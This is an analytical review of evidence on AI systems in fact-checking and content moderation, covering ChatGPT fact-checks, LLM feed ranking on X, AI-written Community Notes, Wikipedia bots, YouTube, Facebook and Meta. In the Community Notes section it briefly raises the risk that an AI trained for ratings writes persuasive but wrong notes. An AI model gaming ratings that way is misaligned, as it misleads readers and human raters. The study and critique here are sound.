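ChatGPT's fact-checks did the most harm when they were wrong or uncertain. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines on which it gave an uncertain verdict rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over all 20 true headlines, the first effect lowers discernment by about 2.6 points (12.8 × 4/20). The second lowers it by about 0.9 (9.1 × 2/20). Together they account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. These estimates are rough because they come from only six headlines and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The fact-checks also had a benefit, making people 11.1 points more willing to share the headlines that ChatGPT correctly labeled true.

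Results from the group that could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments show why random assignment matters. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened its assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. A correct warning is unlikely to have caused this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation. They report no significant increase of this kind among people randomly assigned to see every assessment.

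The comparison with human fact-checks is less reliable than the comparison with the control group. The researchers collected the human fact-check data between March and June 2024, so they did not randomly assign participants from the same pool to ChatGPT or human fact-checks. The human fact-checks were also always correct, began with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. Most of their benefit came from increasing belief in true headlines, for which ChatGPT's answers had usually been uncertain. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers would respond differently to the same answer from a person and from an AI.

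ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and it answered without searching the web. DeVerna and colleagues suggested that real-time search could help with recent news, and chatbots such as Grok now have it. A newer system would probably give uncertain verdicts on far fewer than 13 of the 20 true headlines. But readers may be no better at resisting a wrong verdict, especially one that comes with links. Two of the 2026 studies discussed below examine newer systems that search the web, but they measure whether raters found a correction helpful, not whether readers' beliefs became more accurate.

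### Reordering the feed

Ranking can influence people without giving them a verdict to accept or reject. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 US election season. *Science* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server, where an LLM scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it contained at least four of the eight.

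The study lasted ten days, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group in each of two experiments. It moved polarising posts further down in one experiment (727 people) and added such posts in the other (529 people). The control groups kept X's usual order. Before and after, all participants rated their feelings towards people of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

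People who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues say the effects are as large as the change in American polarisation over about three years. In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions.

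Random assignment makes this good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. The size of the effect is uncertain because both intervals nearly reach zero. We also don't know how long it lasts, since the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Previous experiments had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election in which showing posts in chronological order had no detectable effect on polarisation.

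The study does not show that the LLM's ranking was better in general, because that depends on the goal, which the researchers chose using earlier work that described the eight kinds of content as threats to democracy. Many people would agree with most of the list, but opposing a compromise with the other party is also an ordinary political opinion, and an accurate report about a corrupt politician may give readers a good reason to feel colder. Requiring a post to contain four of the eight kinds reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study did not measure whether the demoted posts were true or whether participants became better informed.

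The second experiment deliberately made people more hostile, so a company with worse intentions could use the same method. Users might not notice, because 74% of participants said the extension had no effect on their experience of X. The study compared the LLM's ranking only with that of X's existing software, so it cannot show whether an AI ranks posts better than human editors would.

### Community Notes: AI writes and people decide

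On X, AI systems can write Community Notes, but people decide which ones readers see. Contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

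r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so viewpoint accounts for as much of the pattern as possible.

Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and f_u is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. Ninety left-wing raters call a note helpful (1), and ten right-wing raters call it unhelpful (0). If f_n is −0.5, the formula predicts all 100 ratings exactly with a helpfulness score of 0. Now suppose 80% of the raters on each side call another note helpful. Approval of this note doesn't depend on viewpoint, so its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A majority vote would rank the first note higher,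 by 90% to 80%, but X's formula ranks the second higher.

Both sides can find a false note helpful if they share a mistake, and a correct note may fail because one side dislikes its conclusion. There is some evidence that the notes shown on X are accurate and useful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccination were entirely accurate, and another study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. The vaccination research predates AI note writers, so its accuracy figure may not hold for their notes.

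In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people but that only people rate the notes. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, describe X's own AI writer, which is now the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time, excluding cases where its note was later deleted.

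These are company figures, though the AI writer's code is open and X publishes its notes data. They show that raters often approve of the AI's notes, but not how many of the notes are accurate. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some people may instead have missed the post, or stopped writing notes because an AI had usually written one already. The number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, so AI writers have probably added more notes than they displaced. X could measure how many they displaced by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many more notes people write on those posts.

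Before anyone rates a note, the AI makes several decisions by itself. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, language models draft the notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After publication, another model can delete a note if its first few ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. The largest feed that X offered AI writers in June contained 682,889 posts. X's own AI writer proposed notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 of those posts got an AI note that raters found helpful. Its first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed that got a helpful note from a human. People approve every note that appears, but nobody reviews most of the AI's decisions not to write one. Human contributors can still write a note on any post the AI skips.

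Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They work at MIT but had written the 2025 proposal with members of X's team. Their system used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the notes. They used about 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

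| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share that reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Fewer AI notes than human notes reached "helpful" status, but AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Their notes therefore often came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers the helpfulness score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note's rating was better 15.8% of the time, and the human note's was better 13.2% of the time.

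Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model estimates the advantage at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters said the note wasn't needed in 37% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI notes they considered unnecessary had often corrected a joke or an opinion. Li and Bakker did not assign posts at random to AI and human writers, so differences in timing or in what raters had already read could still affect the comparison.

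Human raters may also become less reliable as AI writers improve. Li and colleagues warn that an AI trained to earn high ratings could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, and that a large volume of notes could leave raters too little time for each one. Both problems would make it easier for bad notes to get through, even with people making the final decision. X could look for these problems by asking experts to check a random sample of displayed notes and comparing the error rates of AI and human writers from year to year.

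### Whether people accept automated decisions

People might reject an accurate system's decisions simply because a machine made them. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four moderation decisions on real Facebook posts. The researchers randomly varied whether the post had stayed up and described the decision-maker as a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, and their answers added up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

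Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.8 points lower than contractors, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.6, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 points in favour of contractors to 0.4 in favour of algorithms, so the result does not show that people consider the two equally legitimate.

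When participants compared the four directly, about half (51%) named the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% named it as the least trustworthy, almost the same share as named contractors (35%). Some participants said algorithms miss nuance and context. Some of those who trusted the algorithm most did so only if someone checked its decisions or people could appeal to a human.

Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who made it. The legitimacy score differed by about 7.4 points between people who strongly disagreed with an outcome and those who strongly agreed, roughly four times the gap between expert panels and algorithms. The researchers deliberately chose posts that divide opinion, so this effect is probably larger than it would be for spam. The participants were also bystanders, and someone who has just lost an account may care much more about whether a person looked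 at the case.

Community Notes provides newer evidence from people's behaviour. Its rating form identifies AI-written notes, yet raters in Li and Bakker's study rated them at least as highly as human notes on average. People seem willing to accept an AI as an author when other people decide what to display, but they may feel differently about an AI that removes their own post. A platform could test this by randomly assigning appeals to an AI or a human reviewer, telling users which one decided, and asking how fair they thought the process was. It would have to compare users who got the same result, because their feelings about winning or losing could otherwise hide the effect of the reviewer.

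### Whether people are owed reasons and a hearing

Whether people accept a process may not reflect how well it treats them. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that a moderation system needs to be legitimate, meaning its power over users can be justified to them, and that accuracy is only part of legitimacy. He separates easy cases, which have a clear answer, from hard ones, where the context is unclear, a rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following the wording of a rule would defeat its purpose.

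One of his examples is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead." An American may read it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War. Another is the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which Facebook removed for breaking a rule against child nudity but later restored because of its historical importance.

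For easy cases, Huang asks that decisions be accurate, fast and transparent. For hard cases, he thinks the platform owes people good reasons and a chance to take part, for example by commenting or appealing, because reasonable people will continue to disagree about the answer. Pan and colleagues' participants cared more about the outcome than about who decided, but this does not necessarily count against Huang's view, because the study did not test whether a detailed justification or a hearing would help. Participants learned only who had made the decision and, if the post had been taken down, which kind of rule it had supposedly broken.

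A stronger objection is that human review often provides neither. Huang himself notes that moderators sometimes have only seconds for a post. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, told an audience at Harvard that outsourced moderators are typically poorly paid, inadequately trained and traumatised by what they see. Willner was proposing generative AI as an alternative, so he had a reason to stress the current system's failings. But if a moderator spends ten seconds on a post, hears nothing from its author and picks a reason from a menu, the author hasn't had a meaningful hearing.

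This objection refutes the view that any human review is better than none, but it does not show that users are owed less than Huang claims. If neither a hurried moderator nor an AI listens to the user, both fail his test, and the platform should improve the process whichever it uses.

A hearing should at least let users supply information that the first decision lacked, and that information must be able to change the decision. Suppose an AI bans a woman for telling a friend "I'll kill you", and she explains that he had just spoiled the end of a film. An LLM could read her explanation and the rest of the conversation, and would be fast enough to do this for every user. Huang thinks LLMs are more promising for work such as finding context and explaining decisions than for making decisions more accurate.

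An LLM's explanation may sound convincing but not give the real reason for its decision. A platform can test for this by changing the feature the explanation mentions. If the explanation for removing a post cites a threat, but the system also removes the same post without the threat, the threat was not needed for the decision and the explanation is at best incomplete. Platforms should run this test on human moderators too, since people can also be wrong about why they made a decision.

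Some people will still want a human to hear their case, because a person can understand what losing an account means and can take responsibility for the decision. Even a perfectly accurate AI might not satisfy them. Some laws give people a right to human review, but this helps the user little unless the reviewer has enough time to consider the case and the authority to overturn the decision.

Time is the main constraint on human review. Platforms mark about nine million decisions a day as fully automated in the EU's database. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would require about 187,500 people working eight-hour days. If users appealed 1% of the decisions, reviewing only those appeals for ten minutes each would require about 1,900 people across all the platforms, which seems affordable.

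Huang suggests that LLMs could separate the hard cases from the easy ones so that people can concentrate on the hard ones. This would save time, but an AI that misses the joke about the film will probably also classify the case as easy. Users therefore need to be able to request a hearing before a human, even when the AI is confident. Platforms would have to limit repeated or automated requests, or spammers could take up the reviewers' time.

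## Field studies of systems acting without prior human review

When a system acts on real posts, researchers can observe outcomes that benchmarks leave out, such as whether users appeal or break the rules again. But they usually lack reference labels, because nobody labels millions of live decisions. Wikipedia, YouTube and Facebook have each let software act before human review, and what researchers can learn from each case depends on how the system ran.

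### A Wikipedia bot with a cap on its mistakes

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some people insert insults or delete paragraphs. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run on the English-language edition, looks for such vandalism and restores the article's previous version, often within seconds. No person approves the decision first.

The bot's classifier, a neural network, gives each new edit a score between 0 and 1. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the operators choose a false positive rate, here the share of constructive edits that the bot may revert by mistake, and software calculates the score threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. The calculation uses human-reviewed edits excluded from training. If that set contains 10,000 constructive edits, a cap of 0.1% allows ten mistakes, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score among those constructive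 edits.

With an earlier cap of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. By 2024 the operators had lowered the cap to 0.1%, and the bot catches about 40% at that level. Older bots that used lists of suspicious words and similar rules caught only 5% to 10%.

To see what the change of cap costs, suppose that 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism.

| Cap on false positives | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism missed | Constructive edits reverted | Precision |
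|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 275 | 225 | 24 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 10 | 95% |

The stricter cap spares about 14 constructive edits but leaves 75 more acts of vandalism for people to find, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful revert is more than about five times as bad as a miss. If just 100 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, the stricter cap would spare about 15 constructive edits and miss about 15 more acts of vandalism. It would then be better even if a wrongful revert were only slightly worse than a miss, though its precision would fall to about 80%.

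The real error rate should be lower than the cap because the bot applies further checks before it acts. It doesn't revert editors on an approved list or those with many edits and few warnings. It also doesn't normally revert the same person on the same article twice in a day, so someone who loses a good edit can make it again. That person can also delete the bot's warning and report the mistake. The operators examine these reports and keep a public list of them. Any administrator can switch off the bot.

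These arrangements reduce the proof that Wikipedia should require. The threshold formula gives a low threshold when wrongful action does little harm, and a wrongly reverted edit is easy to restore. Mistakes are also easy to discover, since every revert appears in the article's public history. If the true error rate were twice the operators' estimate, other editors could notice and ask for a stricter setting, and most of the damage would be easy to repair. A wrongly banned user has no such remedy, so the same evidence would not justify letting a bot ban people.

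Even on Wikipedia, getting a bot's mistake reversed can be a burden for the editor affected. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a developer described a false positive rate of 0.25% as generally accepted, while another participant complained that it was discouraging to feel "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The exemptions for experienced editors also mean that most of the remaining mistakes affect newcomers, who are the least likely to know how to restore an edit. Research cited in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) found that newcomers who receive sanctions such as reverts are less likely to keep contributing.

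The catch rates come from the bot's developers, though they describe a sound method in which at least two people reviewed a random sample of edits. They also describe a fault that such a sample could miss. The software that collected training edits produced slightly different data from the software that fed the live bot, and the developers thought this might be greatly reducing the bot's effectiveness. After they fixed the problem and retrained the bot, it worked much better.

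### Who gets reverted when an algorithm raises a flag

Volunteers have to find the vandalism that ClueBot NG misses. They can't read every edit, so they look for clues, such as whether the editor has an account. This is efficient but unfair to people who edit well without one. Many editions of Wikipedia therefore also highlight edits that a model scores as suspicious. A person still decides whether to revert each edit, but the model can change whose mistakes people notice.

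TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied these flags on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares edits that score just below a fixed cutoff and get no flag with nearly identical edits that score just above it and get one. If the share of edits reverted jumps at the cutoff, the flag is the most likely cause.

| Flag | Type of editor | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above |
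|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, volunteers were more than twice as likely to revert an unregistered editor's work as a registered editor's work with a similar score. The "likely damaging" flag raised revert rates for both groups, but much more for registered editors, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to less than 6.

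It is harder to say whether the extra reverts were right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a revert, since this suggests that the community considered the revert a mistake. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone this way fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cutoff, from 3.1% to 2.8%. The extra reverts therefore don't seem to have been unusually careless, although few people may bother to defend a stranger's edit.

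Flagging had the opposite effect for registered editors without a profile page, who look like newcomers. At the "maybe damaging" cutoff, the flag raised the share of their edits that were reverted from 5.6% to 18.1%, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a profile, so the gap grew from under 2 points to almost 11. The model was biased against both unregistered editors and registered editors without profiles. A platform can't assume that adding a model to human review will make the review fairer, even if it has done so for one disadvantaged group.

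### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Normally, software flags a video and a person then assesses it. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company decided to let software remove more videos, knowing that many would get no human review and some would have broken no rule. The alternative it considered was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

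YouTube reported the share of appeals that led to reinstatement. The number of removals in the first quarter comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the numbers of appeals come from MyJoyOnline. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
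| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The doubling of appeals is weak evidence of lower accuracy because removals doubled too. The results of the appeals are stronger evidence, because a similar share of owners appealed but YouTube restored videos at twice the previous rate, as one would expect if a larger share of removals were mistaken.

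The true share of mistaken removals could be much higher than 1.4%, since creators appealed only about 3% of removals. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. Creators have less reason to appeal a removal that carries no strike, so some probably accepted mistakes they would have challenged a few months earlier.

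The figures can't show how much worse the software was than the reviewers, because YouTube changed its standards at the same time. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch more violations, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected how many succeeded. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdowns. A fair comparison would have needed a random sample of videos that still went to human reviewers under the old rules.

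YouTube says that each quarter its reviewers find no violation in millions of videos that software has flagged. When fewer reviewers were available, some videos that broke no rules must have been removed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first found 95% of the removed videos, but this figure doesn't show how many of them a person also reviewed.

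Automation also had the benefit of speed. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), a report in Chinese that draws on the Financial Times, relays figures from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. Of the videos removed that quarter, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. This is an excellent result when a video encourages violence, but when the video is harmless, its creator loses nearly the entire audience before anyone can see the mistake. Both cases count as successes in this statistic. By September, YouTube was planning to give human reviewers a larger role again.

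YouTube was more careful with penalties that are harder to undo. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, it removed 2.1 billion comments, up from 694 million the previous quarter, but the number of channels it removed stayed at roughly 2 million. Tubefilter also relays a report that Facebook, which had sent many moderators home too, chose to remove less. Faced with the same shortage of reviewers, YouTube accepted the risk of removing too much, while Facebook accepted the risk of leaving too much up. The removal totals don't show which choice did less harm.

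This evidence dates from 2020 and does not measure YouTube's present systems. The software used then predates today's large language models, and YouTube chose its settings for an emergency. YouTube has also changed how it counts. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists a new method for counting channel terminations from the second quarter of 2025 and corrections to data on comment removals and video reinstatements in 2023. Comparing reinstatement rates from 2020 and 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of whether the software has improved.

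### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, could better isolate the effect of automation. Facebook scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that readers saw them only if they chose to display all comments. It immediately deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

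The data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, gave more weight to scores closer to the threshold, and followed the user for up to 28 days. They did the same for comment threads.

As on Wikipedia, the method relies on the similarity of cases on either side of a cutoff. The cutoff on Facebook was less strict, however. Moderators could delete a low-scoring comment after a user reported it, and other systems could protect a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides one jump by another:

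effect of deletion = (jump in later rule-breaking) / (jump in the share of comments deleted).

Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above. Users whose comments fell just below later have 0.25 comments hidden or deleted on average, and users whose comments fell just above have 0.20, a difference of −0.05. Crossing the threshold changes whether a comment is deleted in only half of cases, so the effect of deletion is −0.05/0.5, or 0.10 fewer hidden or deleted comments per user.

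The estimated effects were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group and follow-up period | Change in comments later hidden or deleted | Change in number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) |
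| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next seven days, so deletion cut that number by about half. Users whose comments were deleted also wrote about a third fewer comments, which accounts for part of the reduction. By a rough calculation, the share of their comments that Facebook acted on fell from about 1.8% to 1.3%. After 28 days, the effect on rule-breaking remained, but the effect on the number of comments was no longer distinguishable from zero. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged people from breaking the rules without discouraging them from commenting, though the wide interval is also consistent with a lasting loss of several comments per user.

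In short threads, deleting a comment reduced rule-breaking even among people whose own comments had stayed up. These people got no warning and could not tell that Facebook had deleted anything, so they probably broke fewer rules because the deleted comment was no longer there to provoke them. In threads with more than 20 earlier comments, deletion had no significant effect. Hiding a comment had no significant effect in threads or among users.

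None of these results shows that Facebook was right to delete a particular comment. The researchers used anonymous, aggregated data and read none of the comments. Comparing comments on either side of the threshold can't show it either, because the method assumes that those just above are no worse than those just below. If the comments just above deserved deletion, so did the ones just below, which Facebook mostly hid rather than deleted.

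The measure of later rule-breaking has the same weakness, since it counts Facebook's own later interventions. Suppose the classifier mistakes talk about boxing for threats. A fan loses a comment about a knockout, stops discussing fights, and has no further comments deleted. The study would record better adherence to the guidelines, although the fan never broke a rule. Someone who did make threats could get the same result by switching to code words the classifier doesn't recognise.

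### Newer studies of live communities

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, later tested the Facebook result for hidden comments in a study that also covered people who only read. They ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a user had reported and that its own model rated as likely to be removed. This cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, because many people had seen them before anyone reported them. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid everything that scored at least 0.70 for toxicity on Google's Perspective. This cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

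Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they created. Grüning and Katsaros think this is because authors weren't told when their content was hidden, whereas a deletion on Facebook came with a warning. This is plausible, since an author who doesn't know that a comment was hidden can't learn from it. The trials did not test this explanation directly, because no group received a notice.

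Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. In the second trial, only about one in 1,700 posts that the control group viewed was offensive by this measure, so removing nearly all the offensive ones barely changed what a typical user saw. Users also rarely wrote offensive content. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is roughly half the average number people wrote, so they could have missed a moderate reduction. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

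Reddit allows a comparison between automated and human moderators, though a less reliable one. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Users who received a message from a bot were less likely to cut back sharply on posting, and more likely to continue without further violations, than users who received one from a human moderator or a shared moderators' account. This counts against the idea that people always respond better to a human. But moderators may give bots the routine cases, such as badly formatted titles, which users can easily correct. Zhou and colleagues also classed accounts as bots if their names contained "bot" or "auto", and such accounts may deliver decisions that a person made.

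Outsiders can test a live filter's accuracy by sending it messages whose correct classification they already know. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which filters chat on the streaming site Twitch, this way. On some data sets, up to 94% of hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or empower people, which Twitch's guidelines allow.

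Those percentages are the worst results from particular data sets, so they don't estimate AutoMod's error rate in ordinary chat. They do show that the filter relies heavily on slurs, so it misses hateful messages that contain none and blocks messages that discuss or reclaim one. The Facebook and Nextdoor studies could not have found this problem, because neither checked the software's decisions against independent labels.

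Field evidence on large language models that remove posts by themselves is still scarce. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots based on OpenAI's models talked with Reddit users after moderators had removed their toxic comments. The researchers then tracked the users' later comments and removals. The experiment took place in real communities, but the chatbots did not judge users' posts.

Tests on stored posts give some reason for caution about letting AI systems act without prior human review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system that acts on every tweet a model flags as hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The study also estimates that roughly 1,000 human moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic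 would require at least ten times as many.

*The Gray Area* used five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities to test language models on decisions that moderators had disputed. The models did worse on these than on undisputed decisions, and they matched moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals. If the same pattern held in live use, a model acting alone would be most likely to err on posts that moderators would have disputed and then kept.

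## Company accuracy figures and the results of appeals

Outsiders have rarely tested language models that remove posts on a live platform, so most figures on their accuracy come from the companies that run them. Meta has published several, but current and former methods of counting errors make accuracy look better or worse than it is in some of them. Appeals provide a second source of evidence because someone other than the original decider reviews the case, but the cases that reach this stage are few and unusual.

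### Meta's switch to language models

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when new AI systems had consistently performed better than its existing systems in all of its tests. Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares the model's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

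This rule puts the burden of proof on the AI and is stricter than a non-inferiority test. But Meta designs the tests, picks the cases and judges the results. "Existing systems" can also be a low standard. If the existing system is an old classifier that often misclassifies satire, a model could beat it and still do worse than a human reviewer on the same posts.

According to the Financial Times, LLMs have since taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta wants them to handle about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of that report differ on the date. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the replacement in 2025, while heise gives no year for it but dates the 90% target to the end of 2026. Most of the replacement probably happened in 2026, soon after Meta had promised a careful, phased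 rollout. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had been testing the new models and would switch to them "over the next few years". In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) still described the testing as recent.

Meta's March announcement also gave early results for three kinds of content. One system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. That is a benefit, but the figure doesn't show how many harmless messages the system blocked. Another cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, although the number of reports also depends on how many impostors users notice. The third found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. This result is the most informative because it covers both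 missed violations and false alarms, but Meta did not say what the mistake rate is a percentage of.

### What "13% fewer errors" could mean

Meta has since claimed that its newer systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the available accounts don't describe how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that no one has independently verified the figures.

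The meaning of the claim could change with the definition of an error. Suppose human reviewers judge a set of posts that includes 1,000 violations. They catch 800, miss 200 and remove 100 innocent posts. An AI that catches 10% more violations catches 880 and misses 120. The number of innocent posts it removes depends on which measure of error fell by 13%.

| What fell by 13% | Wrongful removals by the AI | Compared with the reviewers' 100 |
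|---|---|---|
| All errors, including misses (from 300 to 261) | 141 | 41% more |
| Wrongful removals | 87 | 13% fewer |
| Share of removals that were wrong (from 11.1% to 9.7%) | 94 | 6% fewer |

In the first row, both of Meta's claims are true, but the AI wrongly removes 41 more posts than the reviewers did. Users worried about censorship would judge that result very differently from users worried about scams.

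An average can also hide a group for which the AI is worse. Suppose 90% of the test posts are in English, and the reviewers have an error rate of 10% in every language. If the AI's error rate is 8% in English and 15% in the other languages, its average is 8.7%, which is 13% below the reviewers'. But in the other languages, it makes 50% more errors than they do. An average could also hide worse performance in serious cases if the AI made fewer mistakes than the reviewers about spam but more about threats, or fewer about labels but more about bans.

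Meta has not said how many posts it tested or how it selected them. With error rates near 10%, it would need thousands of posts to distinguish a 13% reduction in errors from chance. It is also unclear who supplied the reference labels. If Meta's most experienced reviewers did, the humans in the comparison were presumably less experienced, and the result would not show that the AI can replace the experts. According to heise, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers also labelled the test posts, the test could count the models as correct when they repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

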